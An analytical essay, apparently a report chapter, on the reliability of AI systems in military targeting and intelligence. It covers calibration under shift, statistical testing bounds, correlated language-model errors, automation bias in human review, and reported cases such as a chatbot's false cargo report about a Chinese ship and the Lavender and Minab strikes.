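In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Daniel Simpson, then a major general responsible for Air Force intelligence and surveillance, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The heat sensor from the previous section, with civilian readings centred on 0 and military readings on 2, shows how this can happen. On a hot afternoon, every reading rises by 1. A reading of 2 used to mean an 88 per cent chance of a military vehicle, but now means a 50 per cent chance. The software still returns 0.88, because it has no information about the weather. Its error rate over all vehicles rises from 15.9 to 26.1 per cent. Its average confidence in its answers also rises, from 84 to about 86 per cent.

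A neural network's scores can look like probabilities even when they do not match real frequencies. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that the usual final step turns the network's internal numbers into positive values that add up to 1. With the correction that the paper fits to one image classifier, a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of about 0.66.

According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) still finds models overconfident on shifted images and attributes much of this to their reliance on fine visual detail, which shift tends to alter. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration error rose under shift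 in older image models but fell in current ones. Error can fall when a model is underconfident on familiar images, because harder images lower its accuracy towards its confidence scores.

Training methods are improving too. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) reports a method with lower calibration error than most rivals at every level of image corruption tested. It also tested a language model on three sets of questions that differed from the set used to adapt it. Overconfidence under shift, though common, is therefore not inevitable. But these experiments used everyday photographs and quiz questions, and nobody was trying to fool the models. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes calibration under shift as "still largely under-studied", even for ordinary images.

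Engineers can correct scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's internal numbers by a constant chosen to make the scores fit a set of labelled examples. After a shift, the old constant may be wrong, and choosing a new one requires labelled examples from the new conditions. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) makes this point about networks that analyse linked data, and it also applies to the sensor on the hot afternoon. Subtracting 1 from every reading would fully correct the sensor. A unit could find this correction by driving a few of its own vehicles past the sensor, but it can't do the same with an enemy's new tank.

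### How many trials show that failure is rare

A few hundred test images are enough to show that a detector is wrong about 40 per cent of the time, but it takes many more images to show that a detector almost never fails.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

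p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run of n trials without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. At this confidence level, 100 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 3 per cent. A thousand rule out a rate above 0.3 per cent, which would still allow 39 failures across the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

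The trials must be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 30,000 images in 17 minutes, but they show the same few vehicles in the same light. The trials must also be representative, which means that each condition appears as often as it will in use. Thirty thousand trials without a failure in the desert put no bound on the failure rate in snow, and a commander who wants the same assurance for snow alone needs 30,000 trials in snow. Someone must also establish the right answer for every trial. According to Manson, the NGA has a contract worth 700 million dollars just for labelling data.

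Armed forces accept an ordinary missile after fewer than 30,000 test firings because engineers also have evidence from their knowledge of its parts and the physics of flight. For a learned system, simulation and knowledge of the sensor can provide some of this other evidence. Requiring an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too strict when the alternative is analysts who get 16 per cent of objects wrong. The bound matters most when someone claims that a system is safe enough to need little checking.

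Combat is a poor substitute for a test, even though it produces many cases. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, collecting 30,000 cases would take nearly three months. Investigators would also have to find out what each strike had hit.

### What an update does to the evidence

A model's clean record is weaker evidence about later versions, because retraining changes the model's parameters and can introduce mistakes on images that the old version handled well. The update that restored Maven's detections in Ukraine therefore weakened the earlier evidence about how the system behaved elsewhere.

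Test results for the old version still have some value after an update, because evaluators can run both versions on the same field images and count how often they disagree. The two error rates cannot differ by more than the share of images on which the versions disagree. If the old version is wrong on 5 per cent of images and the new one gives a different answer on 4 per cent, the new error rate lies between 1 and 9 per cent. People can then narrow the range by checking only the images on which the versions disagree. This takes much less work than a new test, but it covers only the conditions in the field images used.

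Replacing a language model with one from another company changes far more. The new model may word its answers differently, refuse different requests and invent different facts, so testers have less reason to expect old results to apply to it. The January strategy allows 30 days for fielding a new model. At 340 cases a day, that would yield about 10,000 cases, a third of the number needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The next model might arrive before testers had the rest.

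Some checks on imagery models exist. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, Whitworth said in 2025 that the NGA had formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which describes a model and its limits. By then the agency had accredited two models, one of them within Maven.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of US weapon systems under realistic conditions and is independent of the officials who buy them. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that on 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cut would save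 300 million dollars a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Former senior defence officials warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Pentagon risked losing critical independent oversight.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the reorganisation a year later. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some of them in fields they did not know. They told GAO that the loss of expertise made weapons more likely to reach the forces with undocumented shortcomings.

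| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

GAO's figures show that the office has regained some posts, but in January 2026 it still had only half as many as before. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation it funds, was doing for the office. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

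GAO looked at weapons programmes in general, so its findings don't show that any particular AI system went untested. The services also run their own tests. Still, when Feinberg promised "rigorous testing" for Maven in March 2026, the department's independent office had half its former civilian posts. A learned system that changes every few months needs repeated tests, which take more staff than a single test before purchase.

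### Software that flags doubtful cases

If tests cannot show beforehand where a system will fail, software might flag doubtful cases as they arise. One approach is to compare each new image with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference is large. The simplest version raises the alarm when the system's confidence score is low, so it misses unfamiliar images that still receive high scores.

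More elaborate detectors measure how far an image lies from the training examples. They may catch a lens covered in spray or a landscape unlike any in the training set. They don't help on the hot afternoon, because a reading of 2 was ordinary in training. They may also miss a rocket launcher disguised as a farm lorry, because the disguise is meant to look familiar. Over 100 vehicles, the software could detect that the average reading had risen from about 1 to about 2. But the average also rises when an armoured column arrives, so somebody has to find out why it rose.

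Another approach is abstention, where the software withholds doubtful answers. The rule against classifying readings between 0 and 2 is an example, and it left an error rate of 4.4 per cent. With the same rule on the hot afternoon, the software answers for 58 per cent of vehicles instead of 52, and gets about 14 per cent of those wrong. Abstention works well for ambiguity that the system has learned to recognise, but it can't be relied on when a change makes the system more confident.

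Conformal prediction offers something stronger, a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one label, the software returns a set of labels, such as "military", "civilian" or both. Engineers choose an acceptable failure rate α, for instance 0.1. They take n labelled cases that played no part in training and give each a strangeness score, often 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right label. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, they sort these scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For a new input X, the set C(X) contains every label whose strangeness does not exceed the cut-off. The guarantee is

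P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the true label. In words, the set contains the truth at least 90 per cent of the time.

The proof requires only that the data be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 in strangeness, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of ranking among the 90 least strange. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets it returns are larger and in the extreme case include every label.

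With plenty of labelled cases from normal days, the heat sensor would return only "civilian" for readings below 0.72, only "military" for readings above 1.28, and both labels for readings in between. On the hot afternoon, the new readings are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the share of sets that contain the true label falls from 90 to 80 per cent. For civilian vehicles it falls to 61 per cent, and the software labels the other 39 per cent as military only. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) is one attempt to extend the method to shifted data.

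Even on a normal day, the guarantee applies to the average, not to the individual case. A vehicle with a reading of 1.3 gets the single label "military", yet its chance of being military is only 65 per cent. The guarantee still holds because the label is almost always right for vehicles with extreme readings. Similarly, a detector's output could include the right answer 98 per cent of the time in clear weather and 18 per cent of the time in snow, and still meet the 90 per cent guarantee if nine images in ten show clear weather. Engineers can calibrate separately for snow, but this guarantees only the average over snowy images, not the result for a particular vehicle.

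Fresh labelled cases from the place of use can restore the guarantee after a shift, as long as conditions then stay the same. The method needs at least nine such cases before it can ever leave out a label at 90 per cent coverage, and at least 9,999 at 99.99 per cent coverage. Until a unit has collected those 9,999 cases under the new conditions, the method can guarantee 99.99 per cent coverage only by including both labels, "military" and "civilian", in every set.

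## How errors multiply and lose their warning signs before a decision

An error rate describes a single output, but a commander usually receives a product built from many, after software has searched thousands of places, combined the results and put them into words. That product can be wrong far more often than any single output behind it.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 sites, of which 100 are military, and correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the military and the civilian sites. It flags 95 of the military sites, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilian sites, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16 per cent, are correct.

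The share of true targets among everything a system examines is the base rate, here 1 per cent. If b is the base rate, s the share of military sites that the detector flags and f the share of civilian sites that it flags, the chance that a flagged site is military is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The same detector gives very different results as b changes:

| Military sites among 10,000 | Military sites flagged | Civilian sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
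|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The top row applies to evaluators who test on equal numbers of military and civilian images, while one of the bottom two may apply to a unit searching a whole province. For 95 per cent of flags to be correct when only 1 per cent of sites are military, the detector would have to mistake no more than about one civilian site in 2,000 for a military one, instead of one in 20.

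Confidence scores have the same weakness. In the earlier heat-sensor example, a reading of 2 meant an 88 per cent chance of a military vehicle because half of all vehicles were military. If only one vehicle in 100 is military, the same reading means a 7 per cent chance. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but in a war they usually have to guess it. The unit could raise the threshold to 3.3, so that it showed only vehicles more likely to be military than civilian, but it would then miss 90 per cent of the military vehicles.

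A flagged site is not necessarily attacked, though, and armed forces often use a detector on sites they already suspect from other intelligence. If that intelligence narrows the 10,000 sites to 1,000 without excluding any of the military ones, 68 per cent of the flags are correct.

Human review also helps. Suppose analysts re-examine all 590 flags and are right 84 per cent of the time on military and civilian sites alike, the accuracy of human analysts in the Pentagon's 2024 data. If their mistakes are independent of the detector's, they keep about 80 military and 79 civilian sites. The share of correct flags triples to 50 per cent, but the list still contains about as many civilian sites as military ones.

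### Many judgements behind one conclusion

Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from industrial inspection. A classifier is right on 95 per cent of images, but a large item may need 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

About one item in five would come through without an error, so the claim that one should expect a wrong overall result every time is slightly overstated. For 95 per cent of items to be free of errors, the classifier would have to be right on 99.83 per cent of images.

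A strike plan also rests on many judgements, such as what an object is, exactly where it is, who is nearby and what a weapon would do to the building next door. The calculation applies when one wrong judgement makes the conclusion wrong, but some mistakes do little harm, such as confusing two models of the same military lorry.

Having several checkers judge the same claim can make an error less dangerous, because only one of them has to notice it. If three checkers each independently miss 20 per cent of errors, all three miss only 0.8 per cent of errors.

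However, errors are rarely independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a simple statistical model to describe the errors of a group of language models. Each system has a hidden difficulty score for each question, which combines a factor common to all the systems with noise of its own, and it errs when the score passes a threshold. The common factor could represent a misleading question or shared training data. If it accounts for half the variation in the hidden scores, the two calculations change as follows.

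| | Independent errors | Half of the variation shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error in 30 judgements, each 95% accurate | 78.5% | 40% | 5% |
| All three checkers miss an error, each missing 20% | 0.8% | 5% | 20% |

The average number of errors per 30 judgements is 1.5 in every column. Correlation concentrates these errors in fewer conclusions, so more conclusions are free of error, but the rest contain more errors each. Correlation also makes checking less effective. When half of the variation is shared, all three checkers miss an error six times as often as independent checkers would.

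### How often different language models make the same mistake

A headquarters could ask a second language model to check the first one's work. This is cheap and fast, and it would work well if models from different companies made unrelated mistakes.

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when wrong. More accurate models also shared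 more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

Random picking is a lenient comparison because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, which uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. But knowing that a shared mistake was tempting doesn't help an officer who wants a second opinion.

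Taking a majority vote among models does not reliably correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

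*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found more mixed results. On 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics set, all 17 models tested were wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8 per cent accuracy. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 difficult science questions, but someone would still have had to identify the right answer among the wrong ones.

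Intelligence work is often more like forecasting than taking an exam. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are about the same size, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 per cent when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53 per cent when it is 0.2. This is one reason to prefer a second opinion from a person rather than another model, if the person forms it before reading the first model's forecast.

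Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the answers of others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Using a different type of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with software built specifically to make judgements, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such program's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

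Armed forces can still use a second model to detect errors. Suppose the first model answers 100 questions wrongly, and the second also gets 50 of them wrong, giving the same wrong answer as the first on 60 per cent of those 50. Comparing their answers then exposes 70 of the 100 errors. The other 30 appear confirmed, and an analyst may check them less carefully than if there had been no second model. These measurements all come from tests on civilian subjects, so the proportions for military intelligence could be quite different.

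### From a score to a formatted report

Suppose a classifier gives a building a score of 0.62 for "military". The threshold is 0.5, so the analyst's screen shows the label "military site", as it would for a building with a score of 0.97. The analyst writes that there is a military site north of the bridge. A language model puts the sentence into a report with the usual headings, and a planner copies the location onto a list. Each step is reasonable, since a headquarters can't be run from a table of probabilities. But the planner can no longer tell from the list whether the building scored 0.62 or 0.97.

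Leaving out probabilities matters more when a conclusion depends on several uncertain statements. If a plan needs three independent statements to be true and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. A reader who sees the statements without their probabilities cannot calculate this.

Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article the CIA published under a pen name, describes intelligence as work in which decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to others. A military planner, for example, can't personally observe an enemy's missiles. Analysts therefore add phrases such as "probably" and "with low confidence" to tell the reader how far to rely on a statement. A language model can write these phrases too, but unless someone has checked them against results, they may be no more reliable than the model's factual claims.

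Signs of doubt can disappear from intelligence reports even without AI. In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers say two of them once ran well-placed human sources who filled gaps in their information with inference. Their reports were detailed and consistent, and passed review easily for months. The officers see the same danger in AI systems, whose answers rarely express uncertainty and are formatted like briefing documents. They recommend treating a model as a source and asking about its record on the particular task.

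Repeated rewriting can also change a document's content. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Bubble and the Growing National Security Problem*, an opinion piece from a vendor, cites a Microsoft test in which leading models corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content over 20 exchanges. If the damage was spread evenly, each exchange corrupted only about 1.4 per cent, and a person checking one revision at a time could easily miss it.

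### The false report on a Chinese ship's cargo

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the case public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

The underlying intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot wrongly answered that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI write this up as a standard intelligence report and sent it to others in the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis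 look like a conventional intelligence product.

Accounts differ on how the chatbot got its material. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government holdings. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both. If the analyst supplied everything, investigators reconstructing the error would find all the evidence the chatbot received in the saved prompt. If the chatbot searched government databases, they would also need a record of what it retrieved.

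Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. The sources described a plan to intercept and board the ship, but some retellings go further, such as Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, which describes a near attack.

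Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The operation stopped. It is unclear who found the mistake. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst. Most other accounts mention only officials. None of the accounts explains what prompted the closer look, the detail that would most help anyone designing a better check.

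CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that internal government tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so which kind it was might not matter much technically. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

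One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is a judgement about what China would have done, and a boarding might have led to a diplomatic protest instead of fighting. Four sources make the outline of the story fairly credible, even though the public cannot examine the report or question the people involved. The many later articles are correlated evidence and add little confirmation, because they draw on the same CNN story.

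### What the ship case says about human checking

People stopped the operation by going back to the underlying intelligence and finding an error that was invisible in the finished report. A rule that let software order an interception directly would have removed the chance to make that check, so the case supports keeping people in the decision.

But people had already failed to stop the error several times. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer and sent out the report. Others used it to plan an operation, and aircraft took off before anyone found the mistake. Each of these people could have asked what the manifest listed. More people in the chain did not provide independent checks as long as they all relied on the same report.

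They should have been cautious because very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If the base rate were one cargo in 10,000 and a tool were right 99 per cent of the time, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would make a true alarm more likely. Even so, such a rare and serious finding calls for a check of the original evidence before anyone plans a boarding.

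Time also helped, because intercepting a ship takes preparation and officials used some of that time to look again. At the pace of the strikes on Iran, there would be far less time for each target. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster because of AI. In Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a source familiar with military policy complains that there is no real guidance on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

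The case can't show how often human checking works, because an error that officials catch at the last minute can become a news story, while one that nobody catches may look like an ordinary operation. One of CNN's sources said that AI systems had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no figures for comparing caught errors with missed ones.

### Marking AI-assisted material and keeping its sources attached

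The officials had to discover that AI had helped produce the report, which suggests that it carried no clear notice. Adding one would take little effort. It could give the tool's name and version, and specify whether the analyst used it to translate, to interpret evidence or only to arrange the text. Readers would then at least know to ask what the chatbot contributed.

If language models spread through the department as the January strategy intends, however, nearly every report may carry a general "AI-assisted" label, which would then no longer help readers decide which reports to check. To be useful, a label has to apply to an individual claim. In the ship report, for example, the sentence about nuclear components could have been labeled as a chatbot's interpretation of the manifest, with the manifest entry attached. An officer who knew something about the goods could then have compared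 the two in a few minutes.

Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst who works for the AI vendor Legion Intelligence, proposes a fuller record. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, he lists what should stay with a piece of intelligence each time it changes hands:

- the customer's original question and the gaps that remain
- the origin and known limits of each source
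- the evidence for and against the judgement, with the analyst's assumptions and confidence
- earlier judgements on the subject and what would change them
- a record of what the AI proposed and what a person accepted or rejected

The problem he describes is real, although he has an interest in the answer because his firm sells AI systems to intelligence agencies. When an analyst pastes part of a report into an AI system, the reviewer does not know what the analyst left out.

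Such a record also helps with correlated errors. Suppose three reports agree that a building is a headquarters. If their records show that all three relied on the same chatbot summary, a reader can count them as one piece of evidence instead of mistaking their agreement for confirmation. The record can also include the original score, so that a planner can still see that the label "military site" was first given a score of 0.62.

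A claim with a source attached can still be wrong, because a language model can cite a genuine document that doesn't support the claim, and the document itself can be wrong or out of date, as was reportedly the case with the intelligence behind the Minab strike. A date beside the claim would make old material easier to spot. Many readers of a report may also not have permission to see the intercepts behind it. In that case, someone with access has to check the claim against the source and sign for the result, and the reader has to trust that person.

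Agencies have not settled how to check AI-generated information or express confidence in it. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that analysts were experimenting with ways to validate and cite insights from AI. The level of confidence that should accompany those insights is still an open question. The Pentagon's principles already require its AI systems to be traceable, but according to Schuler, CNN found that organisations follow different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

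None of these proposals comes with a measurement of how many errors it would prevent. Attaching the evidence to each claim is still the more promising remedy, because it makes it easier to do the comparison that exposed the ship error. It also takes time. An analyst may now receive machine-generated connections in seconds and then wait hours or days for colleagues to validate the sources, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to act without waiting.

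## What a person can catch when approving each recommendation

When a system cannot act until a person approves the particular action, that person works as a second detector. The software looks for targets, and the reviewer looks for mistakes in what the software recommends. If a share e of the recommendations is wrong and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones, the share that gets through is

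e(1 − d)

If the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong (e = 10%), a reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong ones (d = 30%) stops 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations and approves the other 70.

Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If this reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones, 855 remain, and 70 of the 925 approved recommendations are wrong. The review then lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

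The catch rate d can fall as the volume of recommendations rises. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a staff that carefully examines 100 and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones lets two through. If software raises the number to 1,000 at the same error rate and the hurried staff catches only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, it lets 70 through, 35 times as many.

### What decides how many errors a reviewer catches

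The time available for each recommendation limits what a reviewer can catch. Ten reviewers who work twelve hours each have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations if nobody takes a break. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, look at the imagery, compare it with other intelligence and record a decision. If every recommendation needs both an imagery analyst and a lawyer from the same group of ten, each of them gets 3.6 minutes. The headquarters would need 84 reviewers to spend an hour on every recommendation.

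Reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. If they have 120 hours for 1,000 recommendations, spending two minutes on each of 900 routine cases leaves 54 minutes for each of the other 100. That helps a lot if most of the wrong recommendations are among those 100, but someone has to choose which cases get the extra time, and confidence scores can be a poor guide in unfamiliar conditions.

Planning may already be faster than this. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War, and that one person had since planned twice as many in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 2.4 minutes per target. His claim in October works out at 14 seconds per target, so the vendor's figures differ by a factor of ten.

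Extra time helps little without independent information. A reviewer who receives a label, a summary and a point on a map can reread them for an hour without learning that the building is a school. Raw imagery helps, but less than an analyst's general accuracy suggests. Analysts in the Pentagon's 2024 data identified 84 per cent of objects correctly. If their mistakes were independent of the software's, they would also catch 84 per cent of its errors. But images that software misidentifies are often hard for people too. For example, if the software is wrong on 10 per cent of objects, and half of the variation in difficulty is common to the software and the analyst, an analyst who is right on 84 per cent of all objects would catch only about 55 per cent of the software's errors.

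A reviewer's expertise determines what they can do with the information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

People also miss more when they expect to find nothing. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Better software may therefore make its reviewers less alert. Suppose developers halve the error rate, e, from 10 to 5 per cent. If reviewers still catch 30 per cent of the mistakes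 (d), the number of wrong approvals per 1,000 recommendations falls from 70 to 35. If d drops to 10 per cent because reviewers rarely see a mistake, the number falls only to 45.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. If the software is right nine times in ten and the reviewer has nothing else to go on, agreeing every time produces the fewest mistakes, but d is then zero and the review catches none of the software's errors.

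Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a task close to targeting. Participants gave an answer, received advice from what they understood to be an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and describing the adviser as highly competent also affected how much people relied on the advice.

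The task resembles the identification step in targeting, but the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign knowledge of AI at random. People who know a little about AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that a short course would make officers trust AI too readily, but it gives armed forces a reason to measure the effects of such a course before relying on it.

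*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people working with AI to each working alone. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better, presumably because people often overruled it in the wrong cases.

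Analysts were much more accurate than Maven in the 2024 data, and combining human and machine judgment tends to help when the human is more accurate. If the models have since overtaken the analysts, human review might reduce average accuracy. A commander could still reasonably want it, because wrongly approving a strike may kill civilians, while wrongly rejecting one usually loses an opportunity. Most of these experiments count all mistakes equally.

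*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a paper from the Wharton School, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles, some with access to a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those with access were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five, which corresponds to a d of about 20 per cent. Their confidence still rose. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right weakened the effect but did not remove it.

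These puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer, so people are unusually likely to get them wrong, and an online volunteer has little reason to work hard. A targeting officer has training, colleagues and legal duties, but may also be tired and under orders to keep up. It isn't clear which set of differences matters more, so 20 per cent is not an estimate of d for a headquarters. The finding about feedback is worrying because participants learned within seconds whether an answer was right, whereas a targeting officer may wait months to learn what a strike hit, or never find out.

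### Lavender and the 20-second review

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described a review much shorter than 7.2 minutes. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender, a machine-learning system, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then approved broad use of the lists.

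One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong.

Checking that the target was male made some sense because the armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list was almost certainly a mistake. But the check could not catch a man whom the software had confused with someone else, or a male relative who had been given the target's phone. For those errors d was zero, and it would have stayed zero even if the officer had spent five minutes confirming that the person was male.

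The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and Israeli directives. Part of the disagreement may be about written rules versus practice, since officers in a hurry can skip an independent examination that directives require. But the military also disputes what the software does, and outsiders have no records that would settle either point. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent therefore remain specific claims by a small number of insiders.

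### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account so far is Bloomberg's September reconstruction, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and who describe small failures that added up.

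The military's main intelligence database, MIDB, still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard years after a wall had separated the school from the compound. A 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the database that informs targeting. The Decoder, summarising a June report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

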